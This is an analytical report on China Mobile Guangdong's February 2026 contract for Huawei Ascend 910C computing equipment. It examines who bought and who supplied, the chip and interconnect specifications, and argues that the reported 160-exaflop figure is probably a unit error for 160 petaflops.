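# China Mobile's $22 million Huawei data center contract of February 2026

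## The contract, the companies and the terms needed to read it

On 9 February 2026 the technology news site TechNode reported a contract worth 155 million yuan, or about $22 million, for AI computing equipment in southern China. The project involved China Mobile Guangdong, the state-owned carrier China Mobile's subsidiary in Guangdong province, and would use hardware from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and processors. The terms excluded imported equipment. Many readers took the news as a verdict on Nvidia, an American chip designer that was not involved but had long been the leading supplier of AI processors.

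In a one-paragraph item credited to the Chinese site TechWeb, TechNode reported that China Mobile Guangdong had "won" the contract, although it was the buyer, and would build a support platform for a larger computing service. The platform would use Huawei's Ascend 910C computing cards, connect them with Huawei's Lingqu link technology, and follow a system design that TechNode calls Tiangong. Huawei's OceanStor A800 would store data the processors need quickly, and its OceanStor Pacific 9550 would provide bulk storage. TechNode put the computing power at 160 exaflops, or 160 million trillion operations a second. That is surprisingly high for one provincial project, since GMT8 Press' *China Mobile and China Unicom initiate centralized procurement of computing power servers* (2025) had put the three national carriers' combined total at somewhat over 100 exaflops the previous September.

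That item does not mention Nvidia. *China Mobile's AI Data Center Energy Efficiency Strategy 2026*, from the market-intelligence company Enki AI, lists the headline "China Mobile buys Huawei AI chips worth $22 million over Nvidia" and dates it to November 2025. Because the sums match, this is probably the same deal with the wrong date, though a line in a vendor's table is weak evidence. The headline describes a purchase of chips, while the contract was for a platform that included storage and links.

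### The three companies

China Mobile is the world's largest mobile carrier by subscribers, according to Tomás (2021) in *Huawei, ZTE secure new contracts with China Mobile*. It operates through provincial subsidiaries that sign their own contracts, while headquarters also runs bulk tenders for all of them (centralized procurement). Huawei is a longtime supplier; in 2021, it and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, split a network order of 14.9 billion yuan that covered 31 provinces. China Mobile also builds data centers and sells computing power to governments and companies. Its "other" business lines, which include AI, brought in 46.6 billion yuan in a single quarter, up 12.7%, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. The carrier plans to triple its AI computing power by 2028 using homegrown chips, and Sean (2026) reported in *China Mobile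 AI Cards* that it planned to spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027. Capacity reported that state firms, including China Mobile and its rival China Telecom, will operate most of the data centers in China's $295 billion AI infrastructure plan.

Two projects from 2026 illustrate this business. In Taizhou, a city in Jiangsu province, China Mobile broke ground on an AI computing center with a total investment of 1 billion yuan and room for over a thousand servers, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *One-Billion-Yuan AI Computing Center Project Launched in Taizhou* (2026). In Shanghai, a district agency agreed to pay the local subsidiary, China Mobile Shanghai, 50.7 million yuan to design a cloud platform, supply and install the equipment, and provide technical support, according to Pudong Big Data Center's *中国（上海）自贸区基础云平台2026年建设项目的合同* (2026).

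Huawei sells its AI processors under the name Ascend. The line began with the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech by Huawei's rotating chairman (Xu, 2025). The 910C, a later version of the 910, became widely known in China in 2025, when Huawei began selling it in large linked systems. By September of that year, Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers, including telecoms companies. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, whose figures appear in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Earlier Ascend chips had struggled to win over private firms, according to Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026).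 When TechNode's report came out, the 910C was also close to being replaced as Huawei's newest chip, since Xu had promised the first of the Ascend 950 series for the first quarter of 2026.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company held about 95% of the Chinese market before American export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Those controls then held up sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced accelerators. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it, Beijing had begun steering buyers toward domestic chips. In the autumn of 2026 Xu said that Ascend now outsold Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though he is an interested party and Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Nvidia's hardware also still appears in Chinese public purchasing. C4ADS's *AI Chips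 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract award for four Nvidia A100 accelerators, a model whose export to China the United States has restricted since October 2022, to a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

### What an AI data center consists of

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they developed from chips for drawing images, while Huawei calls its own neural processing units (NPUs). Chinese tenders count accelerators in "cards", after the circuit board that carries the chip. General-purpose processors run the operating system and send work to the accelerators. One Huawei system has 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors, according to Forrester's *Huawei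 Just Raised The Stakes*.

Buyers and sellers measure accelerators by how many arithmetic operations the hardware can do per second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second (10^15), and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops (10^18). Chinese tenders often shorten petaflops to "P", so "15,000P" means 15 exaflops. These are peak rates, which real programs rarely reach.

TechNode's figure of 160 exaflops is for FP16, which is arithmetic on numbers stored in 16 binary digits, or bits. A computing speed means little unless the precision of the numbers is also given. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and AI models tolerate a good deal of rounding. Xu gave the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, as 1 petaflop in an 8-bit format and 2 petaflops in a 4-bit one.

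For scale, Shenzhen, the largest technology hub in Guangdong, has a cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910C cards with about 11,000 petaflops of computing power, Digital Today reported, citing the *South China Morning Post*. That is about 1.1 petaflops per card. Xu gave a lower figure in his keynote, up to 300 petaflops for 384 chips, or about 0.78 petaflops each. Roughly one petaflop per card is close enough for a first check of any claim about the 910C's computing power.

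Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split the work among many. These accelerators must keep exchanging intermediate results and sit idle while waiting for data, so they need fast links. A supernode, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD in English, is a group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. The first to use the 910C, the Atlas 900 A3, holds up to 384 chips. Its link technology is Lingqu, which Huawei calls UnifiedBus in English. The Chinese name means a well-connected transport hub, and Xu traced it to a phrase that a Ming dynasty statesman used to describe the river city of Hanyang in 1595. Xu said Huawei puts so much effort into links because it has no access to the most advanced chip manufacturing and tries to make up for weaker chips by using more of them and connecting them well.

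TechNode's report names two storage systems. One is a bulk tier, which keeps training data and finished models. The other is a fast tier, which can hold files and also the intermediate results that a model produces while working through a long document. The model will need those results again, and reading them back can take less time than recomputing them. China Mobile's subsidiary in Hubei province tried this with an OceanStor A800, an Ascend supernode and Huawei software that manages the stored results. Telecoms Chamber's *Huawei and China Mobile Hubei Complete China's First Carrier Industry Validation* (2026) reports up to 372% more output on long texts, a best-case figure that comes from Huawei and China Mobile Hubei themselves.

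CUDA is the software layer through which programs use Nvidia's accelerators, and CANN does the same job for Huawei's. A program tuned for one needs rework before it runs well on the other, which gives customers a reason to stay with their current supplier. Chinese tenders also use the two names as categories, where "CUDA" does not necessarily mean Nvidia. The Standard's *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders* reports that Kunlunxin, a Chinese chip designer, won orders for China Mobile's AI projects with CUDA-compatible chips, while a Huawei-related company won a share that required CANN.

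Public buyers often order these parts together. Guangxi Information Center's *广西壮族自治区信息中心智能算力服务采购* (2026) is a tender for a regional government cloud. In one lot, the center is buying a service that includes at least 354 petaflops at FP16, at least 500 terabytes of fast storage, a network and a management platform. The *项目需求书* from the government of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, is more detailed. It lists items including AI servers, several kinds of network switch, installation, staff training, three years of upkeep and a warranty. The bidder has to buy the equipment, install it and hand over a working system.

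### What a reader has to settle first

"China Mobile picked Huawei over Nvidia" packs several claims into one sentence, and a procurement record may support some of them and not others.

In a tender, at least two parties could have picked Huawei: the purchaser, which issues the tender and pays, and the winning bidder, which may buy the hardware from another company. The chip supplier may not appear in the paperwork at all. Huawei did not bid for a 2026 China Telecom server order, for example, but companies with ties to its Kunpeng processors won about 8.16 billion yuan of it, roughly 71% of the total, according to Chinese trade press figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Secondhand reports can also introduce errors. GMT8 Press' *ZTE Wins the Bid for the Southeast Region Smart Computing Center Project* (2026) names ZTE as the winner in its headline but Zhongtian Technology, a different company,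 in its text. Before asking why China Mobile preferred Huawei, one therefore has to find out which company wrote the specification, which paid, and which only delivered.

The 155 million yuan might have paid for accelerators and little else, or for a whole platform that also included storage, switches, software and several years of service. The choice of chip has a different significance in each case, because the buyer of a platform may have chosen a complete system from one maker, with the accelerator included. The stated computing power is also relevant here, because it should bear a sensible relation to the price.

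"Over Nvidia" implies that Nvidia was in the running. The award shows what the buyer thought of Nvidia's product only if the buyer could have chosen it. Nvidia had to be eligible, meaning that the tender's terms allowed a foreign product, and available, meaning that a buyer in Guangdong could lawfully get a suitable accelerator at the time of the award. Eligibility depends on the import exclusion, and on whether China Mobile, its customer or a government rule imposed it. Availability depended on the US government, which decides what Nvidia may export, and the Chinese government, which can discourage or ban Chinese companies from buying it. Both governments changed their positions more than once, so the date of the award and the exact model matter.

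Even a genuine order can be weak evidence of a company's strategy if it is small compared with everything else the company buys. To judge how much the $22 million matters, we can compare it with China Mobile's other orders for AI hardware from about the same time, separating what a single province buys from what headquarters buys for the whole group through centralized procurement.

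## Who bought and who supplied

TechNode's item does not establish that China Mobile Guangdong was the buyer, although most readers of the February news assumed it was. The item identifies no purchaser and reports that China Mobile Guangdong won the contract, which is what a supplier does. Chinese tender documents list the parties under fixed titles, so they would normally show who bought and who supplied, though the parties listed depend on the stage of the tender.

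### From tender notice to contract

The purchaser first issues a tender notice that describes what it wants and often sets the highest price it will accept. The notice names no supplier because nobody has bid yet. When China Mobile invited bids for AI storage in October 2026, it estimated a quantity of 640 sets, set a ceiling of about 2.34 billion yuan before tax, and planned to award the order in shares, according to the telecoms news site C114通信网's *23.35亿元！中国移动智算存储集采，规模为640套* (2026). Some notices also name a tendering agent, a company that runs the process for a fee. The company at the head of the Guangxi government cloud tender, 广西国力招标有限公司 (2026), is the agent, and the purchaser is the regional information center, which had budgeted 71.96 million yuan.

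After evaluators score the bids, and before it awards the contract, the purchaser publishes a candidate notice listing the leading bidders, often with their prices or proposed shares. Pingzhi Information, a company in Hangzhou, told its shareholders in its *Notice of Candidate for Bid Winner Announcement* (2026) that it was a candidate for a China Mobile computing cluster, with a bid of about 137 million yuan, and warned them that both the award and the amount were still uncertain.

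The purchaser confirms the winner and the price in the award notice. For example, a school in Foshan, Guangdong, bought teaching equipment, including exam terminals and laboratory desks, in August 2024. A summary of the award notice on the investing site Moomoo lists the school as purchaser, along with the tendering agent, the five evaluators and the winner's scores for technology, commercial terms and price. China Mobile Guangdong's Foshan branch won at 1.15 million yuan.

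The purchaser and the winning supplier then sign a contract, usually as Party A (甲方) and Party B (乙方). In a lease of computer rooms to the Shanghai Welfare Lottery center, for example, Party A is the purchaser and Party B is the winning supplier, China Mobile Shanghai. Even a contract may not fix the final amount. The data center builder Chengdi Xiangjiang (2026) told investors about a contract with China Mobile Zhejiang that the carrier had not yet signed. The price was a framework amount, so the builder's actual income would depend on the carrier's later orders.

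A China Mobile tender can go from notice to award in just under five weeks. The company opened a tender for AI supernodes on 29 September 2026 and listed its candidates on 28 October. On 2 November the camera maker Dahua announced that its subsidiary had won a share, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026). Reporters may write "won" at any point after the candidate notice, so the 155 million yuan in the February report could be a bid price, a fixed contract sum or a framework amount.

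### Buyer or winning bidder?

TechNode credits TechWeb for its report on the February contract, but searches in Chinese and English turn up neither TechWeb's original article nor an award notice for the project. Those documents would show who bought and who supplied. Only a headline and one translated paragraph are available.

TechNode's report gives conflicting evidence about whether China Mobile was the buyer or the supplier. According to the headline, China Mobile signs a deal, which suggests a carrier buying equipment for itself, but a winning bidder also signs the contract. TechNode then writes that China Mobile Guangdong "has won" a contract "to build" a support platform, which describes a supplier. However, the support platform is for "its large-scale computing platform", and the only possible owner named in the sentence is China Mobile Guangdong, which suggests that it was the buyer.

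A translation error could account for the conflict. In a headline, the Chinese verb for winning a tender, *zhongbiao* (中标), normally comes after the winner and before the purchaser's project. In 证券时报's *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目*, for example, the server maker Changjiang Computing comes before the verb and China Mobile after it. But in a headline about a purchase, the purchaser often comes first, as China Mobile does in C114's headline about storage, and a translator could mistake it for the winner. It is equally plausible that TechWeb named a customer and that the English version replaced the name with "its".

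China Mobile Guangdong could also have won the work from another company in the China Mobile group, which would make both "won" and "its" roughly right. China Mobile buys from companies it has ties to. For example, it owns more than 5% of Dahua, so the supernode award to Dahua's subsidiary counts as a related-party transaction.

TechNode's wording slightly favors China Mobile Guangdong as the winning bidder, because "won" has a definite meaning in procurement, while "its" is often used loosely. That part of the sentence was also carelessly edited, with the word "for" appearing twice in a row. This evidence is thin, and the purchaser's name in an award notice would outweigh it.

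That notice could be in one of several places. China Mobile publishes its own tenders on its procurement website, where C114 found the storage notice. Government bodies use public procurement platforms and file their contracts with the finance authorities, so if China Mobile Guangdong was selling to a government agency, a search of China Mobile's site alone would miss the record.

### China Mobile as a seller

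A provincial China Mobile company winning a contract from another organization would not be unusual. The clearest example is the contract for Pudong's government cloud in Shanghai. Pudong Big Data Center, a district agency, signed as the buyer (Party A) on 16 June 2026, and China Mobile Shanghai signed as the supplier (Party B). The agency pays 80% of the 50.68 million yuan after delivery and the other 20% after final acceptance. The agency also has a 51.96 million yuan contract for the same project with the Shanghai branch of China Unicom, a rival carrier.

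No hardware brand appears in the main text of the China Mobile contract. The parties left models, versions and quantities to other documents, including the agency's tender file and the carrier's bid. If these documents conflict, the bid takes precedence over the agency's list of requirements, so the bid is the first place to check which processors Pudong is paying for.

Pudong's contract also requires China Mobile Shanghai to get the agency's written consent before subcontracting work, give the agency a copy of each subcontract, and remain responsible for the result. The main text has no similar rule for the carrier's equipment suppliers, so the agency can know who installs a server even though the public record doesn't identify its manufacturer.

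Other sales are smaller and more varied. In April 2026 兴安县人民检察院 (2026), the public prosecutor's office of a county in Guangxi, drew up a contract worth 896,000 yuan to upgrade the monitoring system in its office at a detention center. The contract explicitly labels the prosecutor's office as purchaser and China Mobile's Guilin branch as the chosen supplier. Fengxian, another Shanghai district, rents cloud capacity from China Mobile Shanghai for 4.83 million yuan a year, according to 上海市奉贤区大数据中心's *2026-2027年度区政务云互联网中心（二）云资源租赁的合同* (2026). In a rental like this, the carrier buys machines in one transaction and sells the use of them in another, so it appears as the purchaser in one set of records and the supplier in a second set. A reader who finds only one set sees only part of the arrangement.

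### Who chose the Huawei hardware

If China Mobile Guangdong was the purchaser, it would have written the specification or adopted one from headquarters. If it asked for Ascend accelerators by name, or for servers that run Huawei's CANN software, it chose Huawei itself. If it asked only for a certain amount of FP16 computing power on Chinese equipment, the winning bidder chose Huawei and China Mobile Guangdong accepted the offer. TechNode's wording that the project "will use" the 910C fits both cases.

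If China Mobile Guangdong was the winning bidder, an unnamed customer set the requirements, probably including the import exclusion, and the carrier put together a bid to meet them. The narrower the requirements were, the less freedom the carrier had. If the customer required the 910C, for example, the carrier had no choice of accelerator.

Carriers can have considerable influence over the equipment in such bids. In May 2026 China Mobile's Guangxi subsidiary bid for a government project in that region and had to state where its products came from. Its declaration lists 18 items. ZTE makes 15 of them, including two models of computing server and all the switches and storage. Three other Chinese companies, KunTai, H3C and iSoftStone, make one computing server each. The carrier gave every manufacturer's street address but did not name any processor's maker, so the bid does not show whose chips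 it was selling.

The claim that China Mobile picked Huawei is therefore fully true only if China Mobile Guangdong was the buyer and had asked for Ascend. If it was a bidder, it picked Huawei as a reseller would, for a customer whose preferences are unknown.

### Why Huawei's name may be missing

Huawei supplies processors to other companies, which build them into servers and sell the servers under their own brands. Those companies bid in the tenders and sign the contracts, so Huawei is not a party to the China Mobile contract.

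China Telecom's server order of June 2026 is the best-documented recent case, although it concerns general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators. Liu (2026) reported in *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* that the carrier wanted 40,000 servers for 2026 and 2027 and set a price ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan, or about $1.7 billion. One package was for 28,000 servers with processors that, like Huawei's Kunpeng, use a design licensed by the British company Arm. The other was for 12,000 "C86" servers, whose Chinese processors can run software written for Intel's and AMD's x86 chips.

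智东西 lists six candidates for the Arm package: Huakun Zhenyu, PowerLeader (Baode in Chinese), Changjiang Computing, Kunlun Technology, Baixin and China Great Wall. Huawei is not among them. The candidates for the C86 package were ZTE, H3C, Inspur and Lenovo. According to Liu, all six companies in the Arm package had public links to Kunpeng, but the notices did not disclose which processors they had offered.

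The Next Web cites a trade press figure of 8.16 billion yuan, or roughly 71% of the order, for companies with ties to Kunpeng. This cannot be a total of chip sales, because the notices did not name the processors. The trade press seems to have taken the value of the whole Arm package and credited all of it to companies tied to Huawei. Huakun Zhenyu, the first-ranked candidate for that package, bid 8.149 billion yuan, and ZTE, first for the C86 package, bid 3.287 billion. The two bids add up to 11.44 billion, just below the ceiling for the whole order, so each was evidently a price for an entire package. The Arm package makes up 71% of that total.

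Huawei's Arm processor is quite a good guess for what is inside the servers, because China Telecom asked for Arm machines and every company it selected has ties to that processor. But a company that works with Huawei can also sell servers with other chips, and companies other than Huawei can license Arm's designs. A model number for each server would make the guess much safer.

Huawei earned far less than 8.16 billion yuan from the order. That sum is the price of complete servers, which also contain memory, drives, power supplies and a case, and it has to cover the assembler's margin. Huawei receives only the part that pays for its processors and whatever else it supplies, and the notices contain no figure for its sales. Liu may well be right that the order is a major victory for Huawei, but that claim is about how widely the company's processors are spreading.

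The same server makers appear repeatedly in carriers' AI hardware purchases. Huakun Zhenyu, PowerLeader and Baixin were also candidates in China Mobile's supernode tender that autumn, as was KunTai, whose server China Mobile Guangxi had offered in its own bid in May. Reporters differ on whether to credit the server maker or Huawei. 证券时报 named Changjiang Computing in its headline about the company's supernode win, while 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026) described an August order from China Mobile as a further commitment to Huawei's Ascend. Someone counting headlines could easily record a single order twice.

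For the February contract, TechNode lists the accelerator model, the link technology and two storage systems, all from Huawei, but doesn't name the company that sold them. This is more detail about the equipment than China Telecom's notices or the main text of the Pudong contract contain. TechWeb may have got it from the tender documents, the winning bid, or publicity by one of the companies involved. Publicity would fit TechNode's closing remark about the commercial progress of Chinese computing technology. Huawei could have sold the equipment directly to China Mobile Guangdong. It could also have sold accelerators to a server maker, which sold servers to an integrator, which sold a finished platform to the carrier. In that case, each of them took part of the 155 million yuan.

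## How much computing 155 million yuan buys

TechNode gives no quantities for the equipment in the Guangdong project. The only clue to the project's size is its reported computing power of 160 exaflops at FP16, which is almost certainly a thousand times too high. If the correct figure is 160 petaflops, the platform has about 205 Ascend 910C chips, a little more than half the number in a full Huawei supernode.

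### The Ascend 910C

The 910C is two processors in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, describes two identical pieces of silicon, or dies. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices (the tables of numbers that make up an AI model) and 48 cores for simpler arithmetic. The paper calls the chip only "Ascend 910", but *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), which covers the same 384-chip system, identifies it as the 910C.

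Each die has 64 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 1.6 terabytes a second, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on software for these systems. A chip has two dies, so it has 128 gigabytes in total. The connection between the dies carries at most 540 gigabytes a second, about a third of the speed at which a die can read its own memory, so programs run best when each die works mainly on data in its own memory.

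Joining two dies also gets more performance out of an older manufacturing process. SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, makes the 910C's main die on a 7-nanometer-class process, according to a press article that Lockwood quotes in his notes. The article compares SMIC's abilities to those TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, had in 2019 and 2020.

Xu rated the 384-chip system at up to 300 petaflops, or about 0.78 petaflops a chip, but did not state the precision. Zuo and colleagues report that one chip can read 6,688 tokens (word fragments) a second, or 4.45 for every teraflop (a thousandth of a petaflop) of peak speed, which implies a peak of about 1.5 petaflops. They ran the model with 8-bit numbers, which accelerators typically process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the 16-bit (FP16) peak should be about 0.75 petaflops. That is within 4% of the figure from Xu's rating, so 0.78 is safe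 to use.

### Lingqu and "Tiangong"

Lingqu connects the chips in two stages. In Huawei's 384-chip system, each server holds eight accelerators, four general-purpose processors and seven Lingqu switch chips that pass data between them. A second layer of 112 switch chips, housed in four separate racks, connects the 48 servers. Each of these chips has 48 ports, one for every server. Data therefore takes the same small number of steps between any two accelerators, and the second layer has enough capacity for all the servers to send at full speed at once.

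According to Zuo and colleagues, a chip loses less than 3% of its link speed when it communicates with a chip in another server rather than its own, and the extra delay is under a millionth of a second. In most AI clusters the drop is much larger, so engineers try to keep the parts of a model that communicate most within one server. With Lingqu, they can spread those parts across the whole system.

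The full system has 448 switch chips across both layers, more than its 384 accelerators, so the price of any Lingqu system covers switches as well as accelerators. TechNode does not report whether the Guangdong platform is a full supernode, part of one, or several smaller groups.

TechNode mentions a "Tiangong architecture" between the cards and the Lingqu bus, which suggests that Tiangong is the name of the overall system design, but searches turned up no document that defines it. Zuo and colleagues call the design of the 384-chip system CloudMatrix. Tiangong could be a newer Huawei name for something similar, or a name that China Mobile or an integrator gave this project. Without a definition, the term doesn't help estimate the platform's size or cost.

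### The two storage systems

The OceanStor A800 is meant to supply data fast enough to keep the accelerators busy. When storage is too slow, the chips sit idle, a problem that Zuo and colleagues blame on older systems built around disks. An AI cluster also uses storage for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved regularly during training so that a fault does not wipe out weeks of work. A checkpoint of a large model can take up several terabytes.

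In its government cloud tender, for example, Guangxi Information Center requires 500 terabytes of fast storage with at least 100 megabytes a second of bandwidth per terabyte. That makes at least 50 gigabytes a second in total, enough to save a three-terabyte checkpoint in one minute.

Most data does not need that speed and can go on cheaper equipment such as the OceanStor Pacific 9550. In a smaller lot of the same Guangxi tender, the center divides storage in a similar way, specifying eight file-storage servers with ten 7.68-terabyte solid-state drives each and four other servers with twelve 12-terabyte hard disks each. TechNode gives no capacity for either Guangdong storage system. Since such a platform could have a few hundred terabytes or many thousands, storage is the largest unknown in the price.

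### Why the figure cannot be 160 exaflops

At 0.78 petaflops a chip, 160 exaflops would take about 204,800 chips. The 155 million yuan comes to roughly 757 yuan, or $107, per chip, which would also have to cover each chip's share of the servers, switches and storage. Data center accelerators with 128 gigabytes of memory sell for far more than that.

The number of chips is just as implausible. That many chips would fill 533 supernodes, but Huawei had deployed only a little over 300 for all its customers by September 2025. It is also about a third of the 910C chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

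The figure also doesn't fit with what China Mobile owns. The whole company had 92.5 exaflops of AI computing at FP16, according to its 2025 sustainability report, *中国移动有限公司 2025 年可持续发展报告*. One provincial contract for $22 million would have added 1.7 times that amount. The carrier's center in Hohhot, which it presented as the largest run by any telecoms company when it opened, had 6.7 exaflops from about 20,000 cards, according to Yicai's *China Mobile Opens World's Biggest Super Computing Hub Run by Global Carrier*. The Guangdong platform would have 24 times as much computing power.

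Shenzhen's new cluster is a closer comparison because it is in the same province and uses the same chip. The 160 exaflops reported for the Guangdong project would be more than 14 times the cluster's 11,000 petaflops. It would also be twice the 80,000 petaflops that, according to Digital Today, Shenzhen aimed to have in total by 2026. If the figure should be 160 petaflops, the project is about 1.5% the size of the Shenzhen cluster, which is believable for a platform that supports a larger service.

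The most likely explanation is a unit error. Someone spelling out a tender's "160P" for readers could easily have chosen the wrong unit. Similar errors appear in English coverage of Chinese computing. Yicai, for example, explains Hohhot's 6.7 exaflops as "6.7 billion floating-point operations per second", which is too low by a factor of a billion.

The sum of money could be wrong instead. Chinese reports state large sums in units of 100 million yuan, so the contract would be written as 1.55 units, and the true value could be 15.5 billion yuan if the decimal point was misplaced. That would allow about 75,700 yuan a chip, which is less absurd. But the project would still be larger than all the AI computing China Mobile had, and a 15.5 billion yuan order is unlikely to have received only a one-paragraph notice. An error in the computing unit explains the figures with a single change and gives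 a project of ordinary size. This remains an inference because the original notice, which could confirm it, has not been found.

### The price per chip

At 160 petaflops, the contract covers about 205 chips, which works out to roughly 757,000 yuan ($107,000) per chip. Because this is the whole contract value divided by the number of chips, it includes a share of everything else in the platform and of every company's profit, as well as the price of a 910C.

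Some of those other parts are expensive. In a 2026 bid to expand a government cloud in Guangxi, Digital Guangxi Group listed two Huawei switches for an AI network at 780,111 yuan each, which is more than the Guangdong contract's value per chip. The same bid lists 68 ordinary Huawei access switches at 79,500 yuan each and 1.75 million yuan of licenses for Huawei's cloud software.

Searches found no published sale price for a 910C chip or server, so the accelerators' share of the money is uncertain. The closest substitute at this scale is the 3.705 million yuan ceiling in a Guangxi tender for a Chinese-medicine AI research center. The ceiling covers one computing system, a platform to schedule its work, a switch and integration. The tender summary does not include the model or number of accelerators. If the system is a standard server with eight, the ceiling comes to about 463,000 yuan per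 accelerator. That is in the same range as the Guangdong figure, but it is only a rough check because so much about the machine is unknown. Card prices from China Mobile's later bulk orders are better evidence.

### Buying and hiring

The Guangxi government cloud tender is not directly comparable with the Guangdong contract, because Guangxi Information Center is hiring capacity for three years and measures computing power differently. In the tender's first lot, the center set a ceiling of 41.94 million yuan for 354 petaflops. The stated computing power is more than twice that of the Guangdong contract, for about a quarter of the money.

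The 354 petaflops is a "sparse" rating. Some accelerators can skip part of the work when a fixed share of the numbers in a table are zeros, and their makers advertise a peak speed for this case, usually double the normal, or "dense", speed. Most programs do not benefit, so halving the total to about 177 petaflops gives a fairer comparison. The hardware is also quite different from a 910C, since the lot calls for 80 cards, each with at least 4.5 petaflops of sparse computing power and 180 gigabytes of memory.

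The tender's second lot is a better match. It has a price ceiling of 15.22 million yuan for three years' use of at least 35 petaflops. The center lists 13 servers with eight cards each, whose minimum speeds add up to 35.2 petaflops, mostly from ratings it labels dense. It requires 32 of the cards to have 0.376 petaflops, 64 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 1.6 terabytes a second each. Those are almost exactly the specifications of one 910C die, although the center does not name a brand. China Mobile's Guangxi subsidiary, a sister company of China Mobile Guangdong, bid for the lot, so it was evidently willing to do the work for no more than the ceiling.

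| Deal | Computing power at FP16 | Price | Yuan per petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong contract, with the unit corrected | 160 petaflops | 155 million yuan | 969,000 |
| Guangxi first lot, three-year hire | 354 petaflops, sparse | up to 41.94 million yuan | 118,000 |
| The same lot, converted to dense | about 177 petaflops | up to 41.94 million yuan | 237,000 |
| Guangxi second lot, three-year hire | 35 petaflops, mostly dense | up to 15.22 million yuan | 435,000 |

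At the second lot's rate, 155 million yuan would rent about 356 petaflops for three years. This roughly supports the corrected figure, because the price is plausible for a system with hundreds of petaflops but not for one with 160,000. A smaller error is also unlikely. If the true figure were 1.6 exaflops, for example, China Mobile Guangdong's project would have cost about 97,000 yuan a petaflop, less than a quarter of what Guangxi was prepared to pay for just three years' use.

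Hiring should normally cost less than buying. The supplier gets the machines back after three years and can hire them out again or sell them, so one customer does not have to cover their full cost. The supplier may also be offering machines it already has, since the second lot requires delivery within ten working days of signing, which leaves little time to order servers and build a cluster. The price ceiling for a third lot, which covers no more than three months of training, works out at about 3,400 yuan per sparse petaflop per month, only 4% above the first lot's monthly rate. A supplier would probably not accept that rate for such a short period unless it expected other customers to use the machines afterwards.

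On the other hand, a hire price includes running costs that a buyer usually pays separately. The second lot covers maintenance, software, technical support and a team of at least four people. The first lot requires a team of at least six, with staff on site around the clock, and the supplier pays for the electricity even if the machines are in the center's own building. The supplier also receives 30% of its money only when the three years are over.

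Even so, the Guangdong contract looks expensive. Its price per petaflop equals almost seven years of hire at the second lot's rate, which also covers storage, switches and management software. If 160 petaflops is right, either the platform included substantial storage, software or services besides its accelerators, or the buyer paid a high price for the accelerators. Storage is a plausible explanation because TechNode describes two separate storage systems. A list of quantities from the tender or the winning bid would show which explanation is correct.

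### What the peak figure leaves out

A peak rating assumes that every matrix core does useful work all the time. In practice, the cores spend some of that time waiting for memory, other chips and storage. The waiting time depends on the task, so two buyers with the same number of petaflops can get very different amounts of work from them.

Zuo and colleagues report that a 910C running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, handled 6,688 tokens a second when reading prompts but only 1,943 when writing answers. Reading is faster because the chip can process many tokens of a prompt together. It writes an answer one token at a time, and at each step it has to fetch large parts of the model from memory again. When the engineers required each new token within 15 milliseconds instead of 50, the writing rate dropped to 538 tokens a second.

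DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations. At 6,688 tokens a second, the chip therefore does roughly 495 trillion operations a second, about a third of its 8-bit peak. The share is about a tenth for writing, and under 3% with the 15-millisecond limit. Actual use is somewhat higher, because these estimates leave out some of the model's work. Low shares are normal for this kind of task on any maker's accelerators, so they don't show how the 910C compares with Nvidia's chips in practice.

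### Dies, chips and cards

The price per chip also depends on whether one counts each 910C as one chip or counts its two dies separately. Counting dies, 160 petaflops takes about 410, at 378,000 yuan each. Engineers sometimes count this way. Zuo and colleagues spread part of DeepSeek-R1 over 320 dies, or 160 chips. A reader who saw "320 processors" in one document and "160" in another could think one system was twice the size of the other.

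The meaning of "card" is even less clear. Shenzhen's 10,000 cards would have to average 1.1 petaflops each to reach 11,000 petaflops, well above Huawei's own rating of 0.78 for the 910C. At Huawei's rating, the cluster would need about 14,080 chips. The "10,000 cards" may be a size class rather than an exact count, since Chinese companies commonly call any very large cluster a "ten-thousand-card" one. The 11,000 petaflops may also include other equipment or use a higher rating. If the Guangdong cards had 1.1 petaflops each, the platform would need only about 145 of them, at 1.07 million yuan each.

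The same contract can therefore appear to cost from 378,000 to 1.07 million yuan per unit. The price per petaflop is 969,000 yuan however the units are counted, so it is better for comparing contracts, provided both are rated in dense FP16 petaflops.

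## How Chinese public tenders shut out foreign chips

According to TechNode, the Guangdong project "excludes imported equipment". This condition is standard in Chinese tenders, often written as a short statement that the purchaser does not accept imported products (不接受进口产品). If it kept Nvidia's products out of the tender, readers can infer little about Nvidia from Huawei's price.

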